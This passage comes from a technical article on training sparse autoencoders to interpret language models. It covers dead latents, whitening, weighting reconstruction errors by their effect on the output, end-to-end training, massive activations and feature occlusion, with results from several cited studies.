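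Whitening reduced the initial death rate to zero in all of these layers. In Evo1, even partial whitening, which only narrowed the differences in variance, was enough. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation left 49% of latents dead, because the dominant directions are spread over many coordinates. Initializing the latents in the highest-variance directions worked only when Simon and colleagues confined every latent to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

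A dominant PC1 doesn't necessarily cause this kind of death. In the middle of GPT-2, PC1 dominates mainly because of first positions, which under TopK can't affect the competition between latents on other tokens. Once the tokens have equal norms, GPT-2's effective rank is 46% of its dimensions at layer 11, and centring leaves no dead latents there. Qwen-2.5-7B would be a more interesting test, because its PC1 dominates even without the first position, but Simon and colleagues did not include it.

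### Initialisation, the loss and language models

The dead latents that $\gamma$ predicts are dead at initialisation, before the loss has produced any gradients. Changing only the initial bias prevents this.

The squared error does affect how long they last. While $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, the mean accounts for a fraction $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ of the average squared norm, which is 98.5% at $\gamma = 8$. Training therefore reduces the error from the mean before almost anything else, and the latents learn to reconstruct it before the bias does. Reweighting the tokens would hardly change this, since every token contains the same offset.

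Other latents die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder on an image generator. It started with no dead latents, but a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its latents. Ghost gradients helped somewhat with these deaths. High learning rates and the Adam optimiser's running averages can also kill latents. When a latent hasn't fired for a long time, both of Adam's averages are close to zero. With the settings of Gao and colleagues, one new gradient then moves a weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, so the latent can easily overshoot and stop firing again.

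Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tried, even though a third of the latents at layer 11 of GPT-2 were dead at initialisation. This evidence is narrow, because they tested only GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, with dictionaries of only 8,192 latents. They did not test any Llama, Qwen or Gemma models.

Gao and colleagues found that 90% of latents died without precautions in a wider dictionary, which had 2 million latents and was trained on GPT-2. A mean offset is an unlikely cause, because their standard setup already starts the bias at the geometric median and normalises every token. Width alone doesn't explain the deaths either, because with 32 active latents per token, an equal share would let each latent fire about 150 times in 10 million tokens. Naihin and Stambler's TopK autoencoder for Qwen3-8B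 also lost most of its latents despite AuxK, until they switched to cosine scoring.

Counting dead latents before the first training step helps to tell these causes apart. For this test, the bias starts at the geometric median, and a latent counts as dead if it never fires on 100,000 tokens. If many latents are already dead, the effective rank is probably too low, and whitening is the remedy to try. If nearly all are alive at first but die later, the cause lies in training, and AuxK, a lower learning rate or a slower increase in the sparsity penalty is more likely to help.

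## Weighting errors by their effect on the model's output

Rescaling and whitening base their weights on the activations' norms and variances, without accounting for how the language model uses the activations afterwards. Only some reconstruction errors change the model's predictions, so a loss could instead weight each error by how much it changes the output.

### The output cost of an error

Let $p$ be the model's distribution over next tokens when it runs on the true activation $x$, and $q_e$ the distribution when it runs on a reconstruction $x - e$. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

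$$C(e) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q_e(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It therefore has a minimum at $e = 0$, where its slope is zero, and for small errors the leading term is quadratic:

$$C(e) \approx e^\top H e, \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[g_y\, g_y^\top\big], \quad g_y = \nabla_x \ln p(y)$$

The vector $g_y$ is the gradient of token $y$'s log-probability. To first order, $e^\top H e$ is half the average squared change that the error makes to these log-probabilities. (An error on one token also affects predictions at later tokens through attention, and a full account adds those costs up.)

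Plain squared error is $e^\top e$, the same formula with $H$ replaced by the identity matrix. It does not account for differences in importance between directions or between tokens.

The weighting should differ between tokens because RMSNorm divides out the activation's norm at the start of each block. The block's gradient at $100x$ is therefore 100 times smaller than at $x$, and its $H$ is 10,000 times smaller. For activations that point the same way, the weighted error at the next block is proportional to $\lVert e \rVert^2 / \lVert x \rVert^2$. Gao and colleagues train on this relative error, so their normalisation approximates weighting by effect on the output. The match is inexact because the residual stream also carries $x$ past the block without normalising it.

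### A small direction that decides the answer

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, $u$, has a standard deviation of 10 across texts and no effect on the output. The second, $v$, is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the log-odds of "are" over "is" are $4v$. After a plural subject, the model gives "are" a probability of 98.2%.

| Reconstruction | Mean squared error | Variance explained | Probability of "are" | Output cost (nats) |
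|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $u$, sets $v$ to 0 | 1 | 99% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Keeps $v$, sets $u$ to 0 | 100 | 1% | 98.2% | 0 |

An autoencoder that can keep only one coordinate will keep $u$ if it minimises squared error, so the model can no longer predict the verb.

In this example $H$ has a single non-zero entry, 0.141, for $v$. If the error in $v$ is 0.1, the quadratic formula estimates its effect on the output as 0.0014 nats, and the exact value is 0.0016. If the error is 1, the formula gives 0.14 and the exact value is 0.60. So the approximation ranks the two directions correctly but can badly underestimate the effect of a large error.

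### How much direction matters in real models

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to the outputs of feed-forward blocks and measured the change in prediction error. A vector's length correlated only weakly with this change, while its direction could alter the effect by up to three orders of magnitude. The gradient predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small vectors.

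They also found that, from layer 3 onwards, GPT-2's loss is more sensitive to changes along the difference between two real activations than to changes along random directions. If that difference is a combination of features, leaving out a feature raises the loss more than adding random noise of the same length does.

To support their case for cosine scoring, Naihin and Stambler tested the effects of direction and norm separately in Qwen3-8B. At each of three layers, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and swapped either the directions or the norms of the two activations. They report that swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence. They don't name the layer for that figure, and their plot of the three layers shows ratios from 87 to 2,560. Elsewhere they report a ratio near 10 for a similar test at layer 18,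 which doesn't match these results.

The comparison also favours direction because exchanging directions produces a larger error than exchanging norms. For example, if two perpendicular activations have norms of 200 and 250, giving the first the norm of the second produces a squared error of 2,500, while giving it the second's direction produces a squared error of 80,000. Even if the model weighted both kinds of error equally, the ratio of their effects would still be 32.

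A second test avoids most of this problem. Naihin and Stambler replaced an activation's direction with a random one at the same norm, or multiplied its norm by a factor between 0.5 and 5. At a factor of 5, the change in norm has about eight times the squared error of the change in direction. Even so, changing the direction had 2.2 times the effect of changing the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. These ratios are smaller than those from the first test, but they are better evidence that squared error overweights errors in norm.

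### Massive activations are flat near their usual value and steep beyond it

High-norm tokens still matter to the model's output. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B raises perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their means does no harm. They found the same pattern in the 7B model.

Squared error is a poor measure of how important these values are. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. A reconstruction that always outputs the mean therefore has a typical squared error of about 20,000 in that one entry, roughly 50 times the whole squared norm of an ordinary token, yet the model's performance hardly changes. Outputting zero instead makes the squared error about 330 times larger, and the model collapses.

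No single $H$ fits both results. Small changes around the usual value do almost no harm, so the quadratic formula would wrongly predict that zeroing does little harm too. RMSNorm may explain why the small changes matter so little. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B both have standard deviations of 5.5% of their means, which is consistent with their rising and falling together. Such changes would alter the token's length but hardly its direction, whereas setting both activations to zero changes the direction completely.

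Removing the weights that produce such values can be just as damaging. Yu and colleagues identified individual "super weights" that models depend on. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the weights at those positions catastrophically degraded all five models tested. Zeroing the largest weights in two models had no effect, so size alone doesn't identify the important ones.

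*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations are only a by-product of using the residual stream for too many jobs. It gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel from which they had to decode their answer. The massive activations reappeared in that channel at the start token, and grew stronger under pressure to make the channel sparse. The paper takes this as evidence that they have a function, which seems reasonable, but models can perform that function in other ways. GPT-2 models with an explicit attention bias had no massive activations and performed no worse.

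### A variable hidden by a stronger one

The toy example with $u$ and $v$ has a counterpart in trained dictionaries. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes feature occlusion, in which a variable that matters causally for a task is missing from the learned latents because a slightly stronger variable overshadows it. The task in the paper is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to name the person who receives something, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Paul had lunch, and Paul handed a letter to".

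A latent lowers the mean squared error by the frequency of its feature times the feature's squared size, so a slight difference in size could decide which features a dictionary represents. Suppose that every activation contains two names, each drawn from 100 equally common ones, with size 1 for the first name and 0.8 for the second. A latent for one of the first names lowers the error by 0.01, and a latent for one of the second names lowers it by 0.0064. A dictionary of 100 latents would represent all the first names and none of the second names. Under TopK with one active latent, even a dictionary of 200 latents would leave out the second name on every token. If the model's answer depends on the second name, the dictionary cannot show why the model gave that answer.

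A dictionary can still be useful for the task despite occlusion. Makelov and colleagues found that, for autoencoders trained on general web text, keeping only the latents with a good interpretation often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing only those latents often degraded it considerably.

### Training on the output itself

$H$ has $d^2$ entries for every token, almost 17 million when $d$ is 4,096. It is simpler to run the model on the reconstruction and train on the exact output cost. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, do this with the language model's weights frozen:

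$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1$$

End-to-end autoencoders drop the squared error at their own layer from the training loss. In an experiment on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents and about 400 million training tokens, they raised the model's prediction error less than 45% as much as ordinary autoencoders did at equal L0.

The table compares three autoencoders with similar effects on the prediction error. The last one adds a term for errors at later layers.

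| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needs about twice as many active latents as one trained end to end for the same quality of prediction. Training end to end took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve the ordinary autoencoder.

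Braun and colleagues also report a direction that matters little to the output, which the ordinary dictionary represents faithfully and the third dictionary doesn't. This is the reverse of occlusion, and it is what one would expect if training on squared error makes a dictionary devote latents to variance that the model doesn't use.

### The same output by another route

A loss on the output doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the activation. Suppose a later block uses the sum $v + w$, where $w$ is a third coordinate that is zero in all ordinary text. A reconstruction with $v = 0$ and $w = 1$ gives the same output as the true activation with $v = 1$ and $w = 0$. The loss is zero, but the autoencoder has reproduced the output through a direction that the model never uses, so the latent is a poor description of how the model produces that output.

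Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves and found signs of the problem. Their purely end-to-end autoencoder had much larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary one, even though their outputs were about equally good. Its latents also differed greatly between random seeds, so many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

Their remedy is to penalise the squared error at the later layers as well:

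$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

Here $l$ is the autoencoder's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ without the autoencoder, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at that layer with it. In the toy case, the residual stream would carry the wrong values of $v$ and $w$ to later layers, where this term would penalise them.

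With this term added, errors at the last layers were nearly the same as the ordinary autoencoder's, and the latents became similar between seeds. At equal L0, automated interpretability scores did not differ from the ordinary autoencoder's. However, the term again uses plain squared error, now at later layers, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back latents that matter less for the output. In GPT-2, the massive activations persist through the middle layers, so the first token could dominate this term too unless it is filtered out.

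### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training also makes it harder to share computation between autoencoders. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that collecting activations for six autoencoders at a middle layer can take up to 48 times as much computation. The extra passes through the model multiply the computation by 4, running the model to its last layer instead of stopping halfway doubles it, and being unable to reuse activations multiplies it by 6.

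His alternative is to train with squared error and add the output cost only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

He recomputes $\alpha$ for each batch so that both terms have the same size, because their ratio varied from 50 to 1,000 between settings. For small errors and a fixed $\alpha$, the loss is

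$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top (I + \alpha H)\, e$$

The identity matrix penalizes even errors that don't affect the output, which discourages reconstructions that produce the output through different computations in the model. The $\alpha H$ term adds weight to errors in directions to which the output is sensitive.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction error between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. On Gemma, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents in about half the time, but it did worse at 20. Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so part of their gain could have come from undoing shrinkage. Karvonen also found improvements with TopK, which doesn't cause shrinkage.

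His results also weaken the claim that squared error finds the wrong latents. A rank-2 correction to the autoencoder, limited to two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Other light adjustments gave similar gains, but the gains didn't sum when he combined the adjustments. Much of the degradation in the model's output therefore seems to come from an error that is easy to correct without learning a new dictionary.

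Fine-tuning had mixed effects on interpretability. For ReLU autoencoders, it improved scores on sparse probing and on a test of editing one attribute of an entity, such as a city's location, without changing its other attributes. It lowered the score for removing a misleading cue from a classifier.

### Choosing latents by their gradient

Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss and change which latents TopK selects. Their g-SAE ranks latent $i$ by

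$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i^\top g \rvert\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to the activation. The second part estimates how much the prediction error would change if the latent were switched off. They set $\beta$ to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the average slope along the decoder directions they sampled was only 0.00002 to 0.00003. The gradient part is thus typically two to three times as large as the ordinary value. A latent with value 2 and a slope of 0.00004 gets a score of 10, and beats one with value 3 and a slope of 0.00001, which gets 6.

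On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK and raised the model's prediction error slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of its latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end training. A latent counted as dead after only five batches without firing. Adding a latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as with TopK, and raised the probability of other tokens less. Three human raters found the method's latents about as interpretable as TopK's, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

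The method needs a backward pass through the model even after training, though this did not noticeably increase the compute needed on GPT-2. A bigger concern is that the gradient depends on the true next token, a weakness shared by Zeng and colleagues' choice of layers. This may bias the comparison of prediction errors in the method's favor, and it makes the encoder hard to use on text whose next token is unknown. Olmo and colleagues point to another limit, which applies to massive activations: if the output is flat around an activation and changes only further out, the local gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger errors.

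### Preserving what a linear probe can recover

A reconstruction can also be judged by what someone else could learn from it. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, fits a linear probe to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and penalises differences between their predictions. If $X$ holds $n$ activations as rows, a ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ turns any list of targets $y$ into predictions $K_X\,y$, with

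$$K_X = X\big(X^\top X + n\lambda I\big)^{-1} X^\top$$

The new term compares $K_X\,y$ with $K_{\hat{X}}\,y$ for random targets, and ordinary squared error stays in the loss. When the only limit is the rank of the reconstruction, leaving out a principal direction with total squared size $\sigma^2$ costs

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

With $n\lambda = 1$, directions of squared size 100, 1 and 0.01 count for 0.98, 0.25 and 0.0001 in the loss. The strongest counts about four times as much as the middle one, instead of a hundred times, but the weakest counts for less than it does under squared error. Whitening without a floor would weight all three equally. The order of the directions never changes, so under a rank limit, random targets alone cannot cause a weak direction to be kept in place of a stronger one.

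In synthetic data where Deshpande marked a weak set of features as important, giving those features more weight reduced the distortion of their probes by about a quarter, with no measurable loss in reconstruction. This would be a natural remedy for occlusion if the researcher already knows which variable is at risk.

On GPT-2 small, the version with random targets reduced probe distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of runs and slightly improved reconstruction. It used 21% more computation per training step. Its average effect on the model's output passed a test for being no worse than the ordinary autoencoder's, but performance on IOI was worse. In a Pythia model, probes restricted to a few latents did not improve. A refitted probe can recover information from any direction, but the language model's weights respond to it only along fixed directions.
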